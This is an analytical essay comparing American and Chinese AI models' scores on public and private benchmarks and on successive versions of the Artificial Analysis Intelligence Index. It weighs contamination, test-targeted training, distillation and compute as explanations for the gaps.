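| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% | 3 |

DeepSeek was close to GPT-5.5 on six of the seven public tests and more than 30 points behind on both private ones. The seventh public test, a set of hacking challenges, had the largest gap of all, so secrecy can't be the only reason DeepSeek fell behind on some tests and not others.

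The two software tests are the most useful pair to compare. GPT-5.5 scored about the same on both, 81% and 78%, but DeepSeek fell from 74% to 44%. DeepSeek was 34 points behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench, a gap much too large to be chance. The margin of error is about 12 points, based on the standard errors in CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2.

But American models' scores fell too. Opus 4.6 dropped from 79% to 60%, and GPT-5.4 mini from 73% to 41%. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, had nearly the same strengths and weaknesses as DeepSeek, the Chinese flagship, scoring within three points of it on every hacking, software and science test in the table.

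The July assessment shows the same pattern in newer models. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, and 42% on PortBench, a private one. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, 87% to 81%, but lost on PortBench, 61% to 78%. Between versions 4.6 and 4.8, Opus gained eight points on SWE-Bench Verified and about one on PortBench.

The gap on ARC-AGI-2 may also represent less time than its size suggests, because American scores were rising so quickly. In a discussion of *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run WeirdML, one of the analysts agreed that an official DeepSeek score of 40% would match levels that American models first reached in November 2025, about five months before V4. CAISI's 46% isn't an official score, and its figures for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are about six points below the official ones. Still, V4 Pro seems to have been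 a big step forward for China, because Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, had scored below Grok 4, an American model from July 2025.

### What DeepSeek and Moonshot chose to report

DeepSeek's own table compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On problems from the February 2026 Harvard-MIT mathematics tournament (HMMT), V4 Pro scored 95.2%, against 97.7% for GPT-5.4 and 96.2% for Opus, according to Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again*. DeepSeek also reported tests where V4 Pro trailed by more. It scored 57.9% on a test of factual recall where Gemini scored 75.6%, and 67.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where GPT-5.4 scored 75.1%.

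The results also depended on which models V4 Pro was compared with. Handy AI's *Model Drop* argues that V4 Pro was near the closed models available at the start of April, but 3 to 15 points behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the tests they shared. CAISI's chart of the disagreement was also selective, showing DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks next to only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 did worse than American models. The full table is a fairer summary because it includes the near-ties in science and mathematics.

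Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) has a longer list, with 35 rows of results: 8 for coding, 12 for agentic work, 3 for reasoning and knowledge, and 12 for vision. Some tests appear twice, with and without tools, so there are about 30 different tests. Moonshot made three of them. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 in 30 rows, GPT-5.6 Sol in 19 and Claude Fable 5 in 12.

Some of these comparisons are hard to interpret because Opus 4.8 answered when Fable 5 refused a request under its usage policy. K3 beat Fable 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, but Opus replaced Fable at some point in 35% of the tasks, according to a copy of Moonshot's later model card on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page. Customers get the same refusals, so the lower score may reflect the service they receive, but it may understate what Fable can do.

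scaling01 also noticed which subjects were missing. Moonshot's launch table had no tests of cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, long documents or advanced mathematics, and none of how many tokens a model needs to reason through a problem. The reasoning section consisted of GPQA Diamond and two rows for Humanity's Last Exam. A count of wins across this list therefore says little about overall ability, though the coding results do support Moonshot's claim to be near the frontier in that field.

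The tests Moonshot initially left out included both strong and weak subjects for K3. The later model card added a test of reasoning over long documents, on which K3 had the best score, 74.7%, ahead of GPT-5.5 (74.3%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (73.7%). It also added CritPt, a test of research-level physics, on which K3 scored 23.4% and Sol scored 32.3%.

### Kimi K3 on problems it had not seen

K3 was weak in advanced mathematics, scoring about 39% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath material, which could help its own models, but that wouldn't explain why Anthropic's models also scored far higher than K3.

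A test in October used problems that were new to every model. First Proof (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten unpublished problems and 24 hours to solve them without human help. Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, and ProofCouncil, which an academic team built around Astra, solved nine. The system built around Kimi K3 solved none, and every answer it submitted had major errors.

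Ten problems is a small sample, but if the two systems were equally good, a result of seven to nothing would happen by chance only about 1.6% of the time. Spending doesn't explain the result, since the K3 system cost about $2,000 to run and Astra cost $36. However, Astra is newer than K3, so the result reflects the state of the field in October more than the gap when K3 came out. The reviewers' other comparison is more useful for judging that earlier gap. They found the K3 system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, which matches the lag of more than seven months that scaling01 found on FrontierMath.

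K3 also did badly in cybersecurity, but mostly on material that was public. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall in the joint assessment by the British and American institutes, while leading US models that the institutes didn't name averaged 76.2%. The main test of exploit development was ExploitBench, which is public.

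In a few newer results, however, a Chinese model scored about as well as a US model on an unfamiliar test. Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 on 100 tasks from an internal benchmark in which models try to take control of a program by exploiting a flaw. According to a passage that Willison quotes, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 6%. At such low success rates, the two are practically tied. On the tax-work test in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, GLM-5.3 scored 21.4%, close to GPT-6.1 Sol's 22%, but Kimi K3 scored 13.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 6.9%. One Chinese model's score is therefore a poor guide to another's.

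### Private and public tests across three years

*How far behind are open models* looks for the same pattern in many more models. It uses 17 benchmarks, 8 private and 9 public, with scores going back to 2023. For each benchmark, the analysts set thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured the lag between the first closed model to cross each one and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. About 110 lags passed the analysts' checks.

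By spring 2026, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The gaps were similar for Chinese open-weight models alone. These results independently support CAISI's estimate, since the analysts have no connection to the US government and used mostly different tests.

The comparison has weaknesses, several of which the analysts point out. The private and public tests cover different subjects. All three reasoning tests, for example, are private. Many scores on the older public tests come from the developers. To keep private questions from leaking, evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosts instead of the developer's own service, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. Closed developers have also had some access to FrontierMath and ARC-AGI questions, which might inflate their models' scores.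 The last two problems would exaggerate the lag on private tests.

*Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports a similar change in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis based 60% of its index on private material and the lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12.

### Objections to CAISI's tests

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and outsiders can't run PortBench. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* thought the most likely explanation was that DeepSeek had tuned V4 for public tests. The commenter also offered a less charitable explanation, that American models do best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run". An evaluator can produce a biased result without cheating, because agentic tests often have bugs, and looking harder for the ones that hurt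 American models will tilt the scores in their favor. The commenter wouldn't be surprised if a Chinese government evaluation came to the opposite conclusion.

Several facts suggest that CAISI's comparison was fair. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score, so it is unlikely to have made a serious error in running the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, made ARC-AGI-2. CAISI has also published findings that favor Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek's low running costs.

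These answers are incomplete. An evaluator can fix its list of tests in advance and still fill it with subjects where it expects its own country to lead. Reproducing a score on multiple-choice questions shows the model was running properly, but it doesn't show the harness suited DeepSeek on a long programming task. Small choices can matter even on simple tests. When CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 in July, leaving out a short formatting instruction that Z.ai recommends lowered the model's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%.

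CAISI ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled but had to send the tasks to outside services to test closed American models, so PortBench was better protected from DeepSeek than from OpenAI. I know of no evidence that an American company trained on the tasks, and Opus's score, 17 points below GPT-5.5's, would be surprising if its developer had. CAISI could answer much of the criticism by publishing a sample of tasks and full transcripts, or by letting a neutral institute run the test.

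### Do Chinese developers exaggerate more?

If Chinese companies simply reported inflated scores, independent evaluators would get lower ones on the same tests. *Close, But How Close* (2026), from the research fellowship program SPAR, checked this by comparing 194 pairs of scores, each made up of a developer's figure and an independent figure for the same model and benchmark. The developers' figures were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6).

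The difference between American and Chinese developers wasn't statistically significant. Donahue (2026) reports a p-value of 0.29 on the project's main page, meaning that a difference at least that large would appear 29% of the time if there were no real difference. Another page reports 0.13, using a test based on ranks. Both are well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The pairs cover only 15 benchmarks, and a nonsignificant result can't show that the two groups exaggerate equally, but it does count against the idea that Chinese developers are uniquely untrustworthy.

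The study can't detect memorized answers, because a model that has memorized a test will do well no matter who runs it. For example, CAISI confirmed DeepSeek V4's GPQA score, but that doesn't show whether the questions were in V4's training data.

Donahue also estimated the national gap using only independent scores and got 1.4%, compared with 6.8% on Artificial Analysis' index. He attributes the smaller gap to removing inflated self-reports. That explanation is hard to reconcile with his other finding, since removing the same inflation from both countries would barely change the gap. The two percentages also come from different scales, so they aren't comparable.

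### Why scores might fall on private tests

*Contamination* is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, since developers collect huge amounts of text from the web, where public benchmarks appear in many places. Outsiders can seldom check for it. For example, NVIDIA, which hosts Moonshot's K3, lists the size of the model's training data and how Moonshot collected it as undisclosed.

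V4's results in contest mathematics are some evidence against contamination as the main explanation. V4 scored 95.2% on HMMT problems from February 2026, two months before its release, which is close to the 96% to 97% that CAISI measured on older contests. A model that depended on memorized answers should have done noticeably worse on the newer problems. The check isn't perfect, because DeepSeek ran the HMMT test itself and the solutions may have been online before training ended.

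Developers can also raise public scores by training a model on many tasks similar to the test questions. Contest problems and bug fixes suit this because a program can check the answers. The model gets better at such tasks, including new ones, but may not improve at unfamiliar work like porting a command-line tool. V4's scores fit this explanation well. So do those of Opus, which improved on SWE-Bench Verified between versions 4.6 and 4.8 but hardly at all on PortBench. American companies have the same incentive to train for well-known tests, though the WeirdML analysts suspect that these companies depend less on such tests because they have more business customers and more varied data.

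Distillation is the most politically significant explanation. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the results. Axios's report of the accusation included no response from the three companies. Anthropic competes with all of them, and readers can't tell from its total how much any one company gained.

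If the average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens. That is tiny next to the trillions of tokens used in a model's initial training, but it could be a lot for the later stages, when developers teach a model to reason and use tools.

Opinions differ on how much distillation has helped. Even Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at rival OpenAI, thinks K3 is too good for distillation to explain its performance. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why K3 is so uneven. This is plausible, because a student model learns most about whatever its developer asked the teacher. scaling01 thinks distillation accounts for some of the progress and tried to date its effect. On Artificial Analysis' index, Chinese labs began improving faster than American ones between August and October 2025. scaling01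 admits this is a weak test, because the same thing would happen if catching up were easier than leading, or if Chinese labs were training for the kinds of task in the index.

A simpler possibility is that the Chinese models are less capable overall because their developers have less computing power. Luong attributes the American lead partly to greater computing power. A less capable model can keep up on saturated tests and still fall behind on harder ones, whether or not the questions are secret. This would explain DeepSeek's poor results on the public hacking challenges and its resemblance to GPT-5.4 mini. It would also fit CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. That model scored 93% on one mathematics contest, against 92% for GPT-5, but only 40% on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, where GPT-5 scored 74%.

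The number of parameters alone is a poor measure of computing power, though. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which scaling01 thinks is more than Opus 4.8 and close to GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot may have had less computing power for the rest of development, such as experiments and the later stages of training, but neither it nor its American rivals publish enough to compare.

Private tests may also be harder, or measure something else. Difficulty explains part of the pattern, since the contest mathematics tests are saturated. It can't fully explain the results on the two software tests, because GPT-5.5 scored only slightly lower on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified. However, SWE-Bench Verified requires a small change to an existing project and gives credit only for complete success, while PortBench requires a whole program and gives partial credit. GPT-5.5 may be unusually good at writing whole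 programs.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The cleanest experiment would change only whether the questions are public, keeping the type of task and the difficulty the same. An evaluator could write new GPQA-style questions, have experts confirm that they are as hard as the originals, and give both sets to the same models. If the scores of Chinese models fell by more than those of American models, contamination would be the likely reason. An easier first step would be to compare each model's scores on the public and semi-private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which are of the same type, after adjusting for any difference in difficulty.

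If scores held up on the new questions but dropped on unfamiliar kinds of work, training aimed at known tests would be a more likely explanation than memorization. Evaluators could check for such training by comparing successive versions of a model, as with Opus 4.6 and 4.8, on a famous benchmark and an obscure one in the same field.

An evaluator can check whether a Chinese model is just less capable by comparing it with an American model that has similar public scores. If the two also score similarly on private tests, the Chinese model's results need no special explanation. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini do score similarly on PortBench, at 44% and 41%. ARC-AGI-2 could have provided a second comparison, but technical problems spoiled GPT-5.4 mini's run. Even a perfect match wouldn't rule out distillation, because developers often train their small models on the outputs of larger ones, and GPT-5.4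 mini may have been trained this way.

Distillation is the hardest to measure from outside. The best evidence would come from training two copies of a model, one with the teacher's outputs and one without, and comparing them on public and private tests. Without that, researchers could check whether a Chinese model makes the same unusual mistakes as Claude, or whether its progress slows after Anthropic closes the accounts.

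## What happened when a leading index was rebuilt around harder, private tasks?

Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its Intelligence Index several times in 2026 and scored some of the same models under both the old and new sets. The index is a weighted average of nine or ten benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100. These comparisons are useful evidence, though weaker than an experiment with matched public and private questions would be. The biggest redesign, in October, widened the gap from 3 points to 12.

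### From v4.0 to v5

VentureBeat reported that the January version dropped three tests that AI companies often cite in their marketing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led the new ranking with a score of 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Later versions shifted further toward long, agentic tasks.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Added or upgraded | Removed | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
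| 4.0 | January | GDPval-AA (professional tasks), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), CritPt (physics research) | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | not stated |
| 4.1 | 16 June | Newer versions of GDPval-AA and two other agentic tests | IFBench | about 20% |
| 4.2 | 4 September | AA-Briefcase (multi-week office projects), GDP.pdf (long documents) | GPQA Diamond | 40% |
| 4.3 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA (work across business software) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 𝜏³-Banking | 45% |
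| 5.0 | 27 October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, revised versions of three other tests | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | 60% |

Artificial Analysis (2026) said in September that it had held back changes to keep the index stable through several big launches, but that frontier models were now advancing too fast to wait. It wanted more realistic tasks and fewer chances for developers to game the tests. It also said the 40% private share in v4.2 was double the previous figure, which roughly matches the 18% given by the published v4.1 weights. "Private" is a broad label here, since for CritPt it originally meant only that the solutions were secret.

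### The gap at each stage

In January the best Chinese model was 4 points behind the leader, according to 虎嗅网. Artificial Analysis' own *Kimi K2.6* (2026) shows a similar gap in April, with Moonshot's model at 54 and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at 57.

The gap then narrowed a lot within a single version. When v4.1 came out on 16 June, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and the best open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached 51 the same month, which cut the open-weight gap from 16 points to 9. In July, Kimi K3 entered in third place with 57, 3 points behind Fable 5.

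The gap was again 3 points in late October. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported a score of 55 for that model under v4.3.2, while Claude Opus 5.5 had 58. Four days after K3.1 Pro's launch, v5 replaced v4.3.2, and K3.1 Pro scored 46 while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. By 8 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 and the best Chinese score was 47, a gap of 18 points.

### Separating the tests from the models

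The table splits the growth in the gap between July and December into the effects of changing the index and of new models arriving. When a new version of the index replaces an old one, any change in a model's score comes from the tests and how Artificial Analysis grades them. If a new model arrives under an existing version, any change in the best score comes mostly from that model. The second row shows how July's two leaders scored on the September tests. Kimi K3's score of 44 in that row comes from *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026).

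| Stage | What changed | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, v4.1 | Starting point | Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 | |
| July's leaders on v4.3 | Tests | Fable 5, 50 | Kimi K3, 44 | 6 | +3 |
| 24 October, v4.3.2 | Models | Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | 3 | −3 |
| 27 October, v5.0 | Tests | Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 | +9 |
| 8 December, v5.0.1 | Models | Fable 5.2, 65 | MiniMax M4, 47 | 18 | +6 |

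By this count, changing the tests added 12 points to the gap and new models added 3. October's jump from 3 to 12 points came entirely from the tests, because each country's leading model stayed the same. Scores are rounded to whole points, so each gap could be off by up to one point and each change by up to two.

The split also counts K3.1 Pro's 11-point gain over K3 as ordinary progress, which may be too generous. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training and says it improved most on tasks involving repeated coding, tool use and debugging. If some of that gain was specific to the kinds of task in v4.3, the new tests exposed a weakness that was already there. Comparing K3 with K3.1 Pro under v5 would help show whether the gain was that specific.

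The gap's growth from 12 to 18 points is easier to interpret. Under v5, the top American score rose by 7 points in six weeks and the top Chinese score by 1. Even that 1 point may not be progress, because 虎嗅网 reports that M4's 47 only tied it with K3.1 Pro, which had scored 46 in October. K3.1 Pro's own score had therefore risen, probably because of rounding or the November regrading of CritPt. Such small shifts are common. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its grading models in August, most scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7.

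The best score alone doesn't show the progress of lower-scoring models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 32 when v5 launched, and GLM-5.4 scored 42 in early December. Chinese developers were improving on the new tests, but none had clearly passed K3.1 Pro's October score.

### Which models lost points?

Other models besides the two leaders also have scores from before and after a redesign. The scores from before the June redesign come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which copied the ranking nine days before v4.1. The August scores for GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 come from Willison, and GPT-6 Astra's October score of 53 comes from 송 (2026) on the Korean news site Wikitree. Artificial Analysis published most of the rest.

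| Change of tests | Model | Country | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4.0 to v4.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 61 | 56 | −5 |
| | GPT-5.5 | US | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | US | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| | MiniMax M3 | China | 55 | 44 | −11 |
| | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | China | 54 | 42 | −12 |
| v4.1 to v4.3 | Claude Fable 5 | US | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 59 | 47 | −12 |
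| | Kimi K3 | China | 57 | 44 | −13 |
| | GPT-5.6 Terra | US | 55 | 42 | −13 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | China | 53 | 36 | −17 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | US | 52 | 38 | −14 |
| v4.3.2 to v5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | US | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 55 | 46 | −9 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | US | 53 | 57 | +4 |

The June redesign took as many points from Google's model as from the Chinese ones. That version gave more weight to agentic tasks, where Anthropic and OpenAI were strong, so it separated those two companies from everyone else. In September, models with lower scores mostly lost more points, whatever their country. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra both lost 13 points. DeepSeek lost 3 points more than Luna, a small American model that started one point below it.

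The October results look different because the split appears to be national. Opus 5.5 kept its score and Astra gained 4 points, so the new tests were not harder for every model. K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both fell a long way, with GLM-5.3 dropping from at least 42 under v4.3 to 32. But these are only four models, all from companies whose position was already clear. Scores for Gemini and smaller American models under both versions would show whether the split was national or again between two leading companies and the rest.

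### Where the 12 points came from

The current version has four equally weighted categories. The table gives the weights and some of the scores that Artificial Analysis (2026) published at v5's launch. A test's contribution to the gap is its weight times the difference in scores. For example, Opus led K3.1 Pro by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has a weight of 15%, so that test contributed 3.75 points to the gap.

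| Category | Test | Weight | Private | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Yes | | | |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Yes | | | |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | No | | | |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Yes | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 or more |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | No | 67% or less | 67% | 0 or less |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | No | 59% | 34% | 3.75 |
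| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Yes | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Yes | | | |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | No | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |

FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science, CritPt and HLE-Diamond account for about 11 points of the 12-point gap. Two tests that anyone can download, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond (a cleaned-up selection from Humanity's Last Exam), account for 6.85 points, more than half of the gap, so secrecy can't be the main reason K3.1 Pro fell behind on v5. Novelty might still be part of the reason, because developers had had little time to train for Terminal-Bench-Science. It is a less convincing explanation for HLE-Diamond, whose parent test had been public since early 2025.

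Chinese models can also do well on private tests. In July, Kimi K3 had the second-best rating on AA-Briefcase, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis. K3.1 Pro also had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a demanding public test. These results fit a model that is better at some tasks than others more than they fit one that had only memorized public questions.

### Two reports of a record low

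Less than three weeks before v5 came out, China Daily reported that the gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk to around 3%, the lowest on record. That figure and the earlier 6% for June both come from Bloomberg Intelligence and appear to belong to the same series, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* mentions only one overall ranking, LiveBench, which regularly refreshes its questions. Chinese models held two places in its global ranking in June. The article also attributes the narrower gap to GLM-5.2's first place in agentic coding. LiveBench is therefore probably the source of the 6% figure, though the article doesn't give the calculation. China Daily doesn't name a benchmark for the 3% figure, but it quotes the same 9% for May, which suggests that both figures were calculated the same way.

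Artificial Analysis showed a wider gap than Bloomberg Intelligence well before v5. In the second half of June, it scored GLM-5.2 at 51 and Fable 5 at 60, a 15% gap. In September, it scored K3 at 44, 17% below Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored 53. The redesign explains the jump in late October, but the two measures already disagreed because they covered different work. LiveBench's top scores are also close together, while the agentic tests in the Intelligence Index still produce a wider spread.

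Both stories could be accurate, since Chinese models may have come within 3% on the questions Bloomberg Intelligence was tracking while remaining far behind in automated research and difficult coding. The China Daily article quotes Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, who considered Chinese models broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. The 3% figure also predates the American launches of November, so it doesn't show whether the gap was still narrow in December.

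### Are the weights arbitrary?

The size of the gap depends on the index's weights, which Artificial Analysis chose by judgment. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from Terminal-Bench-Science, where K3.1 Pro trails Opus by 25 points, to Terminal-Bench 4.0, where K3.1 Pro leads, would cut the 12-point gap to 9.5 points or less. Eliminating the gap would take far more lopsided weights, because Opus leads by at least 16 points on the four tests that produce most of it.

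Some of the weighting is less visible because it comes from how scores are scaled. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis turns into a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. At the test's stated weight of 15%, a rating 100 points higher adds 0.75 points to a model's index score. Dividing by 1,500 instead would make every difference on this test count a third more without changing the stated weight.

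The effort setting matters even more. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort but 35 at low effort, which is below K3.1 Pro's score. The 12-point gap is therefore between the two models near their best, where their running costs are very different.

An average can also show a trend that its parts don't. In June, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated the shrinking lag of open-weight models on the Intelligence Index to zero on 3 December 2026. On 18 separate benchmarks, the same method gave an average lag of just under five months, with almost no trend. MiniMax launched M4 on the predicted day, and it trailed the leader by 18 points. This doesn't quite refute the forecast, because the tests had changed in the meantime, but the 18 benchmarks were the better guide.

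Changing which benchmarks an index includes usually affects the ranking of models less than the gaps between them. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated model quality from thousands of benchmark scores to measure how fast AI prices were falling. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the order of the models, with an agreement of 0.998, but it changed the gaps enough to move the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, which is large compared with the overall decline of 0.73. An index is therefore more reliable for judging which country leads than for judging the size of the lead.

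### Does a redesign favor whoever leads?

Evaluators replace a test when the best models can solve nearly all of it, and they look for replacements that still separate those models. This can increase the measured gap even if no model's ability changes. For example, the full second version of CritPt has 70 problems, but Artificial Analysis left out the 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, Opus scored 61% and K3.1 Pro 45%, a difference of 16 points. If both models would also have solved all 30 of the easier problems, their scores on the full set would be 78% and 69%, a difference of 9 points.

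Removing those problems is the usual remedy for saturation, because they didn't distinguish between the models. But it changes the test rather than Opus's ability, so comparing the 16-point difference with one on the full test wouldn't show that China has fallen back.

The public record gives little support for the idea that Artificial Analysis chose tests because American companies do well on them. It had been working on v5 for months before K3.1 Pro appeared, and it announced in September that the private share would rise again. K3.1 Pro came first on one of the nine tests that v5 kept or added. The June redesign hurt Google badly, and Kimi K3 came within 3 points of the lead a month later despite the harder tests. Still, four of the five tests new to the index since September came from American companies or American-led projects, and an evaluator elsewhere might have tested different kinds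 of work.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) give another reason for changing the tests. They argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so measuring all past models with one fixed set would be a mistake. An index that kept its January tests all year would have been easier to follow but would have measured less of the work models were doing by December.

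### Can the versions form one line?

A chart that joined the gaps of 4, 3, 12 and 18 points would mix at least three scales. No formula that keeps the models in the same order can convert v4.3.2 scores into v5 scores, because the order changed between versions. K3.1 Pro was 2 points above GPT-6 Astra on the old version and 11 points below it on the new one.

Rescoring old models under the new version would solve this, but it is expensive and some of the models are no longer available. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of model designs, found v5 scores for only 15 of its 110 entries at the start of November and now lists the two versions separately. The website Globaia switched its chart of the race since 2023 to the Epoch Capabilities Index because v5 covered only the newest models.

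Alongside v5, Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index, a long-run measure that uses item response theory to put models from different years on one consistent scale. Another way to measure the gap is to count the days open-weight models take to reach earlier frontier scores. By that count, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. A lag of about three months is compatible with the widest points gap of the year because the American leaders' scores were rising quickly. The top score rose by 7 points in the six weeks after v5's launch, and at that pace a rise of 18 points would take about 15 weeks.

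## Do differences grow on long tasks with many steps?

Suppose two models each attempt a task with 100 steps, and any mistake ruins the result. The first model gets each step right 99% of the time and the second 98%. On a test of single steps, their scores would be so close that it would take more than a thousand questions to tell them apart. But the first model finishes the whole task 37% of the time (0.99^100) and the second only 13% (0.98^100).

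If a model fails at each step with a small probability *e*, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/*e* steps. That is 69 steps for the first model, with a 1% error rate, and about 34 for the second, with a 2% error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles this length, so a tiny lead on short questions could become a large one on long tasks.

This arithmetic assumes that no mistake can be undone. In practice, a model that writes a faulty program can run it, see the error message and try again. If it repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, its effective failure rate per step falls to *e*(1 − *r*).

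| Mistakes per 100 steps | Share repaired | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 37% |
| 2 | None | 13% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% |
| 2 | 50% | 37% |

When both models repair 90% of their mistakes, most of the gap disappears. But if two models make the same number of mistakes and one repairs more of them, as in the last two rows, the gap is large, even though a single-step test would show none.

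The arithmetic also assumes that every step is equally hard. A model may instead get through most of a task easily and then fail at the same difficult step every time. Evaluators therefore have to measure whether American and Chinese models differ more on long tasks.

### Research and software projects

Two tests in version 5 of the Intelligence Index involve long tasks. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks in which a model carries out a scientific workflow by typing commands, and the model gets credit for a task only if the result passes every check. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks in real open-source projects. It measures whether the project's maintainer would accept the model's change, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times.

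| Model | Country | Terminal-Bench-Science | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | US | 63% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | US | 59% | 46% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 34% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 13% | 28% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | US | | 25.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | US | 20% | |

The scores come from Artificial Analysis, except the FrontierCode results for Kimi and Gemini, which 杨 reported. In December, 虎嗅网 compared Astra's 63% with DeepSeek's 13% to illustrate Chinese weakness in automated research. That comparison exaggerates the national gap. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the best score among models whose weights were already public, but it belongs to DeepSeek's smaller line of models. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 29 when Astra is compared with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out about a week later.

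On FrontierCode, Opus's 18-point lead over DeepSeek is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error is at most about 11 points. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored about the same as the two Chinese models, so the split isn't purely between US and Chinese models.

The launch results also included GLM-5.3, but GLM-5.4 and MiniMax M4 came out five weeks later, so the results don't show how China's newest models handle this kind of work.

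Neither test measures the effect of length alone, because the tasks are also difficult and cover particular subjects. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses the same kind of environment and pass-or-fail scoring as Terminal-Bench-Science, yet K3.1 Pro came first on it with 67%. For that model, the subject seems to have mattered more than having to run many commands.

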